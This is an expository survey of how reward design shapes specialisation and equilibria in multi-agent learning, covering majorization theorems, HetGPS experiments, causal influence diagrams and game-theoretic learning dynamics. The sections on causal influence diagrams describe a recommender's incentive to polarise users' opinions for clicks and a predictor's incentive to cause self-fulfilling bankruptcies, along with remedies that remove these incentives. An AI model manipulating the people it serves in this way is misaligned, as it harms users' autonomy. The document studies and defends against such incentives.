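The general result depends on whether a function rewards uneven inputs or even ones. Majorization compares how uneven two lists of numbers are. A vector $x$ majorizes $y$ if they have the same total and, for every $k$, the $k$ largest entries of $x$ sum to at least as much as the $k$ largest entries of $y$. Equivalently, one can turn $x$ into $y$ by repeatedly moving some amount from a larger entry to a smaller one. For example, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ majorizes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$, which majorizes $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$.

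A symmetric function is Schur-convex if it never falls when its input becomes more uneven in this sense, and Schur-concave if it never rises. It is strictly Schur-convex if it always rises, except when the change only reorders the numbers in the input.

| Efforts on one task | Sum of squares | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
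| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex and the sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave. The plain sum is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave, because it depends only on the total. If a designer's function applies the same formula $g$ to each effort and adds the results, it is Schur-convex when $g$ is convex and Schur-concave when $g$ is concave.

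### The three theorems

All three theorems assume at least two agents, at least two tasks, and effort that agents can divide as finely as they like.

Theorem 3.1 applies when every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function strictly increases in every task score. The gain is then positive unless every optimal homogeneous allocation is trivial, meaning that all the agents put all their effort into the same task. The proof starts from a nontrivial optimal homogeneous allocation and concentrates each task's effort in fewer agents without changing its total. For instance, if two agents each spend half their effort on each of two tasks, they can take one task each instead. The efforts on each task change from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, so both task scores rise, and so does the team's reward. If both agents already put all their effort into the same task,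 that effort can't be concentrated any further.

The exception matters in ordinary cases. For example, a team might have two agents and two tasks, with a sum of squares as the inner function and a plain sum as the outer function. The best identical choice is for both agents to put all their effort into the same task, which earns 2. Taking one task each also earns 2, so specialising gains nothing. If the outer function instead sums the square roots of the task scores, every identical split of effort earns $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while taking one task each still earns 2.

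Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is always positive when the inner function sums a strictly convex function of each effort and the outer function sums a strictly concave, increasing function of each score (both functions being zero at zero). Under these conditions, the best identical split can put all effort on one task, although they argue in their proof that it never does. This happens, for example, with two agents and two tasks, sixth powers inside and the power 0.3 outside. The gain is still positive in such cases because the outer function has diminishing returns, so a team with everyone on one task can always do better by spreading out.

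Under the opposite curvature, where every inner function is Schur-concave, the gain is zero whatever the outer function (Theorem 3.2). In any allocation, each agent's effort on a task can be replaced by the team's average effort on it. All agents still spend the same total, and no task score falls, because the efforts on each task have become more even. An identical split can therefore always do at least as well.

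This theorem covers rewards that add up everyone's contributions. It also covers a team version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which commanders spread troops over battlefields against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Only the combined force on each battlefield matters, so one commander sending all the troops there is no better than two sending half each. If troops from different commanders fought less well side by side, the inner function would become strictly Schur-convex, and specialising would increase the team's reward unless the best plan in which all commanders act identically sent all the troops to one battlefield.

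Theorem 3.3, which concerns the outer function, assumes that the task scores always add up to the same constant $C$, that none is negative, and that a task with no effort scores zero. The first assumption is needed because majorization compares only vectors with the same total, and a change in the agents' efforts could otherwise change the total of the scores. If the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because the best possible scores are $(C, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the agents can achieve them by all working on task 1.

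The constant-sum assumption is very restrictive. With three or more tasks, effort moved out of one task must add the same amount to the score of whichever task receives it, however the agents divide that effort. Every task score must then be the same multiple of the total effort on that task, and Theorem 3.2 already gives a gain of zero for such scores. Theorem 3.3 therefore adds to Theorem 3.2 only when there are two tasks, or when agents cannot divide their effort and the argument for Theorem 3.2 fails.

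That argument fails for an agent that must choose a single task, because it cannot put the team's average effort into each one. Suppose four such agents face four tasks, each task's score is the average effort on it, and the outer function is the minimum. Identical agents all choose the same task, so the other three tasks score zero and the team's reward is zero. If each agent chooses a different task, the reward is 1/4. If the agents could divide their effort, specialising would gain them nothing under the same reward. A designer therefore has to know both the formula and what the agents can physically do.

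The minimum and maximum in the room-search example do not meet the conditions of Theorem 3.1 either. The maximum depends only on the highest effort, so it is Schur-convex but not strictly so, and the minimum does not rise when a score other than the lowest rises. Amir and colleagues calculate the gains directly for all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. When effort is divisible and there are at least as many agents as tasks, the gain is $(M-1)/M$ if the inner function is the maximum and the outer function is the minimum or the mean. It is zero for the other seven combinations.

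### Tests with trained agents

To test these predictions, the researchers trained one team whose agents had separate networks and another whose agents shared a network. The measured gain was the difference between the two teams' rewards. Unlike the theoretical gain, it can be negative, because a team with separate networks may fail to learn a policy that it could represent.

The simplest test was a matrix game that lasts one step and gives the agents nothing to observe. The researchers trained four agents on four tasks for 12 million frames (steps of simulated experience) and repeated the training with nine random seeds. The table gives the mean gain across the seeds and any nonzero standard deviations.

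| Outer, inner | Divisible effort: predicted | Measured | One task each: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min, max | 0.75 | 0.690 ± 0.026 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, max | 0.75 | 0.722 ± 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Min, mean | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Max, max | 0 | 0.029 ± 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Max, min | 0 | −0.037 ± 0.023 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining four combinations have a predicted gain of zero, and the measured gains were within 0.01 of zero. The paper describes the results as an exact match, which is true when each agent picks one task. When agents could divide their effort between tasks, the gain for minimum and maximum was 8% below the prediction.

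In a larger version, eight agents each picked one of eight tasks, and the measured gain matched the prediction wherever the theory gives a positive gain. But with the maximum outside and the minimum inside, the predicted gain was zero and the measured gain was −0.75 ± 0.5. The team earns this reward only if all eight agents pick the same task, and separate networks often failed to agree on one within the training budget. A designer's choice of network can therefore still affect the result when the predicted gain is zero.

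In Multi-goal-capture, two agents move around a plane with two goals. An agent's effort towards each goal depends on how close it is to that goal relative to the other, so an agent 1 metre from goal A and 3 metres from goal B counts as putting 0.75 into A and 0.25 into B. After 30 million frames, with nine seeds, the gain was 0.21 ± 0.03 for an outer minimum and inner maximum, and 0.12 ± 0.09 for an outer mean and inner maximum. No other combination had a clearly positive gain.

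The theory therefore predicted the right combinations but not the size of the gain, which would be 0.5 for both in the matrix game. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.21 and 0.12 to how hard the best identical policy is to learn. With the outer minimum, the only such policy is for both agents to head for the midpoint between the goals, and teams with a shared network seldom found it. With the outer mean, many identical policies tie for best. If this explanation is right, part of the larger gain comes from failed training rather than from a limit on what identical agents can achieve.

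In 2v2 Tag, two learning agents chase two scripted opponents among obstacles. An agent's effort towards an opponent is 1 once it has caught that opponent and 0 before. The predictions for indivisible effort imply a gain for three combinations. The gain was clear for an outer minimum with an inner maximum (3.47 ± 0.23) and for an outer minimum with an inner mean (1.68 ± 0.24). The paper also counts an outer mean with an inner maximum as a success, but that gain, 0.36 ± 1.44 over nine seeds, is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

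The researchers then ran a game with eight chasers and three opponents. With an outer minimum, the gain was 1.24 ± 0.62 for an inner maximum and 0.11 ± 0.08 for an inner mean, both positive as predicted. With an outer mean and an inner maximum, it was −0.99 ± 1.03. The paper lists this reward as a control, although its formula for indivisible effort predicts a gain, so only two of the three predicted gains appeared. The other two controls had a predicted gain of zero. The measured gain was −0.20 with the mean in both places and −3.7 with the maximum in both places, where agents with separate networks did far worse than agents with a shared one.

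In the football experiment, only part of the reward has the required form. Ideally, one agent dribbles the ball towards the goal while the other blocks a scripted defender. The researchers started with a reward for moving the ball forward and keeping the defender away from it, then added a term that applied an inner and an outer function to how close each agent was to the ball and the defender. Over six seeds, the gain was 1.76 ± 0.72 for an outer minimum and inner maximum, and 1.18 ± 0.11 for an outer mean and inner maximum. It was close to zero when both functions were the mean or both were the minimum. These controls suggest that the specialisation came from the added term and not just from the drill having two such different jobs. However, this is only one drill, and no theorem covers mixed rewards of this kind.

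### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also developed an algorithm called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS) for environments where the theory may not apply. The designer leaves some parameters of the environment adjustable, such as numbers in the reward formula. HetGPS runs one team whose agents have separate networks and another whose agents share a network, and subtracts the second team's return from the first's. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that difference, by tracing derivatives back through every step of the simulation, and adjusts the parameters to increase the difference. Both teams train further in the changed environment, and the cycle repeats. A designer can instead adjust the parameters to reduce the difference, to find environments where identical agents suffice.

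The researchers applied HetGPS to Multi-goal-capture with two adjustable families of functions. One was the softmax, a weighted average

$$T(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{t x_i} x_i}{\sum_i e^{t x_i}},$$

which equals the mean at $t = 0$ and approaches the maximum as $t$ rises and the minimum as it falls. The search started with both functions at the mean. Over 90 million frames and 13 seeds, it raised the inner parameter and lowered the outer one, which is the direction that the theory favours. When the researchers started it from the opposite curvature, with the inner parameter at −5 and the outer one at 5, the parameters averaged 23.0 and −17.2 after 100 million frames, over three seeds. The search also moved in the predicted direction with sums of powers, where the exponents could vary between 0.3 and 6.

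The agreement supports the theory in an environment with movement, but the search could hardly have found anything else, because it adjusted only two numbers and the researchers had chosen both because they control curvature. The softmax also breaks one of the theory's assumptions, since the task score can fall when a second agent helps a little. At $t = 5$, efforts of $(1, 0)$ score 0.993, while $(1, 0.1)$ scores 0.990. The sums of powers don't have this problem, so they are the cleaner test.

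HetGPS needs a differentiable simulator, and it added about 25% to training time in these experiments. The paper suggests alternative methods for simulators that are not differentiable but does not test them. The search is also not guaranteed to converge, because the environment and both teams change together.

### From the best reward to learned behaviour

The heterogeneity gain compares the best achievable rewards, but a team can get stuck well below its best. In the room-search example, if all four agents divide their effort equally among the rooms, each room scores 1/4. If one agent then concentrates on a single room, the other rooms still score 1/4, and so does the team. No agent can raise the reward by changing its split alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though specialists would earn four times as much.

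Using a mean instead of a minimum as the outer function can remove this trap when each agent has to pick one room. If all four agents pick the same room, the minimum gives them zero, even after one of them moves. With the mean, the first agent to move raises the reward from 1/4 to 1/2. As long as any room is empty, at least two agents must be sharing another, and any of those agents can raise the reward by moving to the empty one. The mean has a smaller heterogeneity gain than the minimum here, 0.75 against 1, but it lets agents raise the reward by specialising one at a time. In the matrix game, the trained agents found the specialised solution with both rewards, so the trap did not stop them at that scale. Amir and colleagues list a formal link between the shape of the reward and what agents learn as an open question.

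Even when the agents do specialise, a symmetric reward is the same for all $4! = 24$ ways of assigning four agents to four rooms, one per room.

A positive gain does not mean that the agents need separate networks either. The theory compares teams by what their agents do, and agents with the same network can act differently if they observe different things. In a test in Multi-goal-capture, agents had a sensor that detected others nearby. As its range increased from 0 to 0.35, over four seeds, the measured gain shrank towards zero, because agents with a shared network could see each other and head for different goals. Identical agents can also differ by chance. If four agents each pick one of four rooms at random, they cover all four in about 9% of attempts. The theory does not count the team as homogeneous in those attempts, because its definition requires equal efforts, not just equal policies.

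The theory assumes that agents can carry out any split of effort they choose, but the environment may prevent this. If a wall kept both agents away from one of two goals, the reward formula would still favour one agent per goal, even though the team could not benefit. The paper also leaves open how the rules for changing the state interact with curvature.

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, approach the problem from the side of the environment. They trained pairs of agents in Overcooked, a cooking game in which both agents receive the same reward for delivering soup, and varied the kitchens. Their prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much extra processors speed up a job when part of it cannot run in parallel. If $f(i)$ is the share of the time that subtask $i$ takes, and $s_i$ is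 how much faster a second agent makes it, the overall speed-up from two agents that each do the whole job is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s_i}.$$

Suppose half the work uses a single pot that only one agent can reach at a time, and both agents can do the other half at once. The speed-up is then $S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) \approx 1.33$, compared with 2 if there were two pots. The lower the speed-up, the more the agents should gain by dividing the subtasks between them.

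Across 3,200 kitchens, predicted speed-up and measured specialisation had a correlation of −0.486. A classifier based on the prediction sorted specialist from generalist teams with 74.2% accuracy, which is no better than always guessing "specialist", since 74.9% of the teams were specialists. A second experiment, which used only kitchens of five squares by five, gives much stronger support for the prediction method. The correlation was −0.667, and the classifier was 90.9% accurate, compared with 58% for always guessing "specialist". In both experiments, the researchers measured the best-scoring of several training runs, so a designer who trains a team once should expect less accurate predictions.

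Larger state spaces also made the agents more likely to specialise, even where two generalists would have been more efficient. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising is easier because each agent has fewer routes and actions to learn. A division of labour among trained agents is therefore weak evidence that the reward made specialising the best policy. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the division of labour to differences in the agents' circumstances within the environment.

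Agents can also specialise without any team reward. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical learners compete in simulated markets that rise, fall, move sideways or fluctuate sharply. Each learner starts with a weight of 0.25 on each type of market. A learner that happens to win a few early rounds in one type gets better at it and then wins more rounds of that type. After 500 iterations, one learner had a weight of 0.82 on rising markets and another had 0.75 on sideways ones. Early luck decides which learner specialises in which market, so a designer could not predict this from the payoffs. The curvature test does not apply to these learners because they have no common reward to divide into an inner and an outer function.

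## Reading incentives from a diagram of causes

The curvature test requires the formula for a reward that the whole team shares. A designer can draw a causal influence diagram knowing only what affects what, even if the agents have different rewards. The resulting prediction is weaker, because the designer learns which variables an optimal agent could have a reason to influence, but not a joint policy or a bound on the loss.

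### Nodes and arrows

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) build these diagrams from decision nodes, utility nodes and chance nodes. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, such as its reward. Everything else is a chance node. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first node causally affects the second, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the first node before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

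One example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. When it chooses, it observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the recommender to choose posts that suit the user, but they don't want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable.

The diagram contains no numbers. To calculate anything, a designer has to add a function for each chance and utility node, and the agent's policy supplies the function for the decision node. If a diagram fails an arrows-only test for an incentive, no choice of functions can produce that incentive. A diagram passes when at least one choice can produce it, but the designer's system may use functions that don't.

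### Four questions about a variable

Everitt and colleagues give such a test for four concepts.

| Concept | A variable X has it when | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more by observing X before it decides | An open path links X to a utility that the decision affects |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it could also set X | A directed path runs from X to a utility |
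| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to some change in X | A directed path runs from X to the decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision's effect on X matters to the agent's utility under every optimal policy | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

A directed path follows the arrows forwards. To check for value of control and response incentives, the designer first deletes the arrows from observations that cannot help the agent.

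An open path can run against the arrows, because a variable can be informative without causing anything. Whether a path is open depends on what the agent already knows. A known node blocks a path through it, unless both neighbouring arrows point into the node. In that case, the node blocks the path unless the agent knows it or something it affects. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. The two are unrelated until someone learns that the alarm rang. Then news of an earthquake makes a burglary seem less likely.

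A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, or the reverse. Suppose a program predicts students' university grades. Race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the grade, and the program observes the school. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing to what the program learns from the school. But race has a response incentive, because a change in race could change the school and therefore the prediction. If the designers hide the school, the response incentive disappears and race gains value of information.

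Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour because it ignores what the agent can do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. In the recommender, the user's original opinions can have value of control although the posts come too late to affect them. The instrumental control incentive excludes variables that the agent can't affect.

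### Applying the test to the recommender

The path from posts through changed opinions to clicks satisfies the test for an instrumental control incentive. For the exact definition, let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent made decision $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the agent made its usual decision but $X$ took the value $X_d$. Given observations $o$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

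$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

Suppose that a political post agitates the user and a neutral post does not, with these chances of a click:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neutral post | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The political post is optimal because it agitates the user and then earns 0.7, while the neutral post earns 0.6. If the user had stayed calm, the political post would have earned 0.5. Since this differs from 0.7, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

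Lowering the 0.7 to 0.55 makes the neutral post optimal, so the recommender leaves the user calm. The incentive is still present by the definition, because a neutral post shown to an agitated user would earn 0.4 instead of 0.6. A designer therefore cannot conclude from the incentive alone that the agent will change anyone's opinions, since the agent may have a reason to keep them as they are.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The diagram then has no path from changed opinions to the reward. With the original numbers, the neutral post would earn 0.6 and the other post 0.5, so the recommender would choose the neutral one. The model has to predict the original user's clicks, because training it on users already influenced by earlier posts could bring the incentive back.

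A designer can also cut the path before it reaches the variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) considers a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. It could earn reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy, for instance by predicting that a company will go bankrupt, which scares off investors and causes the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong proposed that the operators toss a biased coin after each question to decide whether to read the answer and give no reward, or leave it unread and score it later. The system can then never gain reward by influencing events through its answer.

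### A test with trained recommenders

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this kind of repair. The designer marks part of the environment as delicate, and the agent's training objective leaves out any gain that comes through that part. In the paper's simplest example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a long route, or 10 for pushing a person into a river and taking the short route. Under the new objective, the agent evaluates its options as if the person stayed on the path. The short route is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short route.

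The researchers also trained neural-network recommenders on simulated users, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommenders showed them, and those who clicked used the service more. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. The researchers changed the score used for this selection to ignore the recommenders' influence on users' preferences. They compared three ways of estimating what those preferences would have been without that influence.

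Across 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An older method, which moved recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

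The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect, though only in one simulation with assumed rules for how preferences change. It also shows that an agent without an incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. The new objective is hard to compute outside a simulator, because experiments alone cannot isolate the effect that passes through the delicate part when there is more than one time step.

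### Diagrams with several agents

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) use these diagrams to find which decisions depend on which others. They call decision $D'$ strategically relevant to decision $D$ if the agent choosing at $D$ has to consider the rule that determines the choice at $D'$.

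You can test for this by adding a node for that rule, with an arrow into $D'$, and checking for an open path from the new node to a utility that $D$ affects and that belongs to the agent choosing at $D$. The path must be open given $D$ and what that agent observes. This is the value-of-information test applied to another agent's rule, as Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019.

One agent's best choice can depend on another's decision rule without the reverse being true. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel, where tips are better, and a cheap one next door. The first taxi's best choice depends on the second's rule, but the second sees where the first has parked, so its best choice doesn't depend on the first's rule. A designer can therefore work out the second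 taxi's best choice for each position of the first, and then use those answers to find the first taxi's best choice.

The taxi game has three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomizes, and this procedure selects only one of them. In one of the others, the second taxi always parks at the expensive hotel, so the first takes the cheap one. This equilibrium depends on a threat the second taxi would have no reason to carry out, because if the first taxi did park at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap one and only 2 at the expensive one. An equilibrium without such threats is called subgame perfect. To predict such an equilibrium, a designer must assume that agents would choose well even in situations that never arise, and training may give them little practice in those.

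### A worker and a hiring system

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use an example in which the dependence runs both ways. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The diagram has these arrows:

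- from temperament to the university decision, and from that decision to the hiring decision (information)
- from temperament, university and hiring to the worker's utility
- from temperament and hiring to the firm's utility

The hiring rule is relevant to the worker because it affects the job offer, which affects the worker's utility. The worker's rule is relevant to the hiring system through a path that runs from that rule to the university decision, back to temperament, and on to the firm's utility. The path is open because its arrows on either side of the university decision both point into that decision, which the system observes. So what the system can infer about temperament from a degree depends on which workers choose to get one.

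The designer therefore has to solve both decisions together, and needs numbers to do it. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, and gets 0 by rejecting a lazy one. If $q$ is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, the firm should hire when

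$$3q - 2(1-q) > -q,$$

which means when $q > 1/3$. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one Nash equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. In another, everyone goes and the system hires only graduates. A worker who skipped university would then get 0 instead of 4 or 3, and the firm loses nothing by rejecting non-graduates because there are none. The diagram and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and neither settles which equilibrium the agents reach.

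The worker's incentives also differ between the two equilibria. Once the designer fixes the hiring rule, the hiring decision becomes an ordinary chance node and the single-agent definitions apply. The worker has an instrumental control incentive on the offer if the system hires only graduates, but not if it hires everyone, because then a degree has no effect on the offer. The path from university through hiring to the worker's utility exists in both cases.

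The equilibria also depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which can change without changing any of the arrows. If university reduced a lazy worker's payoff by 6 instead of 2, the equilibrium in which everyone goes would disappear, because a lazy graduate would end up with -1. A new equilibrium would appear in which only hard workers go and the system hires only graduates.

Adding one arrow, however, can make the outcome predictable. Suppose the hiring system also observes temperament. This blocks the path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility, so the worker's best rule still depends on the hiring rule, but the best hiring rule no longer depends on the worker's. The designer can therefore solve the hiring decision first, and the best rule is to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, with or without a degree. Workers then gain nothing from going to university, so nobody goes. This is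 the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and the designer reached it by changing what one agent observes, without changing either agent's reward.

### Causal games

Workers may decide differently about university if they expect a different hiring rule. An ordinary multi-agent diagram doesn't show this dependence, because the university decision comes first and so has no arrow into it from the hiring decision. The causal games of Hammond and colleagues can represent it by adding a node for each decision rule and for the parameters of every other variable, with arrows between these nodes where one rule depends on another or on a parameter.

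A designer can then distinguish changes that agents adapt to from changes that they don't. For example, the designer might make a hiring system reject all non-graduates, starting from the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. If workers know about the change before they decide whether to go, they all go and get jobs. If they don't know about it, none of them goes and the system rejects everyone.

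The framework can also be used to ask about every equilibrium at once, such as whether a change would increase an agent's expected payoff in all of them. This helps a designer who cannot tell which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the original hiring game, for example, there is no equilibrium in which exactly the hard workers go to university. If they did, the hiring system would hire only graduates, and a lazy worker could gain 3 by getting a degree.

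*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives a systematic way to turn a causal model into a game in which agents move by intervening on the variables they control. Researchers can then use the game to analyse the effects of the agents' strategic decisions.

### What the designer has to assume

The four tests in *Agent Incentives* apply to a single decision. To use them on a Markov game, a designer has to fix the agent's later choices and the other agents' policies, and those policies are often what the designer is trying to predict.

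Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows do not show which of two incentives is stronger. In their 2019 paper, they also acknowledge that the tests can overestimate incentives, because an incentive that the diagram permits may be absent under some sets of probabilities. They expect such exceptions to be rare, by analogy with a known theorem about statistical dependence, but do not prove it. Even if they are right, an incentive that is almost always present may be too small to affect what an agent learns.

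The 2019 paper also assumes perfectly rational agents. It calls this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defends it on the grounds that agents approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent. This is a reasonable argument for using the assumption to ask what a very capable agent might try to influence, but the assumption is little help in predicting what an agent will do when it is halfway through training or stuck at a poor policy.

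Incentives can also depend on what an agent believes, not just on how the world works. The diagrams assume that agents reason causally about their choices, which would exclude an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what an identical copy will do.

Finally, the designer must know the right diagram. This is easier when the causal links follow from the design, as the link from clicks to reward does in the recommender. It is harder when links appear only in some circumstances. Everitt and colleagues recommend game trees for systems whose structure depends on earlier events. In two-rooms, a diagram of either agent's training would correctly omit the other agent, since each trained in an empty grid. A designer who used the same diagram for the two agents together would miss the arrow from one agent's moves to the other's progress, and so would fail to predict the deadlock at the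 door.

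## Proofs that rewards can leave the outcome open

The hiring game and the two drivers' choice of roads both have several equilibria, so a designer who knows every payoff still cannot predict which one the agents will reach. Other games have a single equilibrium that learning agents never settle on. In both kinds of game, predicting the outcome requires information about how the agents learn, which the reward functions do not contain.

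### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes two people to catch, and a hare, which one person can catch alone. The table gives a hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag gives an expected reward of $4p$ and hunting hare gives 3, so stag is the best response only when $p > 3/4$. The game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium gives both hunters a higher reward, but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this, that means hare is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, because hare then gives 3 and stag gives an expected 2.

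Hunters who make occasional mistakes tend to end up hunting hare, because they leave the stag equilibrium more easily than the hare equilibrium. Under log-linear learning, the hunter whose turn it is to revise picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff against the partner's current action and $T$ is the noise level. With $T = 0.5$, a hunter whose partner hunts stag picks hare 12% of the time, since this mistake lowers the payoff by only 1. A hunter whose partner hunts hare picks stag only 0.25% of the time, since that mistake lowers the payoff by 3. In the long run, both hunt hare about 98% of the time and both hunt stag about 2%. Garrido-Merchán describes this tendency toward the risk-dominant equilibrium as a general feature of noisy independent learning.

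However, reaching the long run may take longer than any training run. With $T = 0.1$, a hunter whose partner hunts stag stops hunting stag about once in 22,000 revisions, so a pair that starts with stag may well still be hunting it when training stops.

Exploration can also remove an equilibrium altogether. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, study a form of Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and chooses better actions more often. When this process comes to rest with every action still in use, agent $k$ chooses action $i$ with probability

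$$p_{ki} = \frac{e^{r_{ki}/T_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_{kj}/T_k}},$$

where $r_{ki}$ is the action's expected reward given the other agents' policies and $T_k$ is the agent's exploration rate. Game theorists call such a joint policy a quantal response equilibrium. In the stag hunt with $T = 0.5$ for both hunters, these equations have only one solution, in which each hunts stag 0.25% of the time. With $T = 0.2$, they also have a solution in which each hunts stag 99% of the time. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a designer would need to know the exploration rate to tell whether lasting cooperation is possible.

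In one class of games, the rewards and exploration rates together are enough to predict the outcome exactly. Leonardos and colleagues consider networks of competing agents whose payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. Unlike a two-player zero-sum game, such a network can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs. If every agent keeps exploring, an idealised continuous-time version of Q-learning converges to the same quantal response equilibrium from any starting point that gives every action some probability. If some agents stop exploring, convergence is no longer guaranteed and play may cycle forever.

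### Repeated games

A game can have many more equilibria when agents play it repeatedly and remember what happened. The folk theorem covers games that repeat with no known end. Each agent has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Suppose some pattern of play would give every agent an average payoff above its minimum. If the agents value future rewards highly enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those same average payoffs.

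In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. Besides permanent defection and conditional cooperation, the repeated game has equilibria that favor one agent. In one, agent 1 always cooperates while agent 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting, so agent 1 averages 1.5 per round and agent 2 averages 4. Agent 1 keeps cooperating because any departure from the pattern would lead to permanent defection, which pays only 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.95, neither agent can gain by departing from the pattern.

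The folk theorem assumes that agents can make their actions depend on earlier play. If they cannot, they have no way to make the threats that sustain these equilibria. If everyone knows which round is the last, agents in the prisoner's dilemma again defect in every round in equilibrium. The theorem also shows only that these equilibria exist. Finding out what trained agents do requires experiments, such as those with Harvest, a game in which agents share apples that can run out.

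### Learning that does not settle

In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, two agents each choose 1, 2 or 3. Agent 1 receives 1 for matching agent 2, and agent 2 receives 1 for being one step ahead of agent 1, with 1 counting as one step ahead of 3. When one agent receives 1, the other receives 0. If agent 2 is one step behind, both receive −1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to choose each number with probability 1/3, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.

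Suppose both agents start at 1. Agent 2 gains by moving to 2, agent 1 gains by following, agent 2 moves on to 3, and so on through six joint actions until both are back at 1. This is a version of a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play does not always reach an equilibrium. Under fictitious play, the agents cycle through the same six joint actions and stay at each one for longer and longer. The share of time they spend on each action never converges, whereas in matching pennies it approaches the equilibrium.

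The agents are better off cycling than at the equilibrium, because one of them receives 1 at every joint action on the cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) discusses a three-agent game with a similar cycle, due to James Jordan. Other researchers found that payoffs on that cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium. A designer who predicted the equilibrium in these games would be wrong about both the agents' behaviour and their payoffs.

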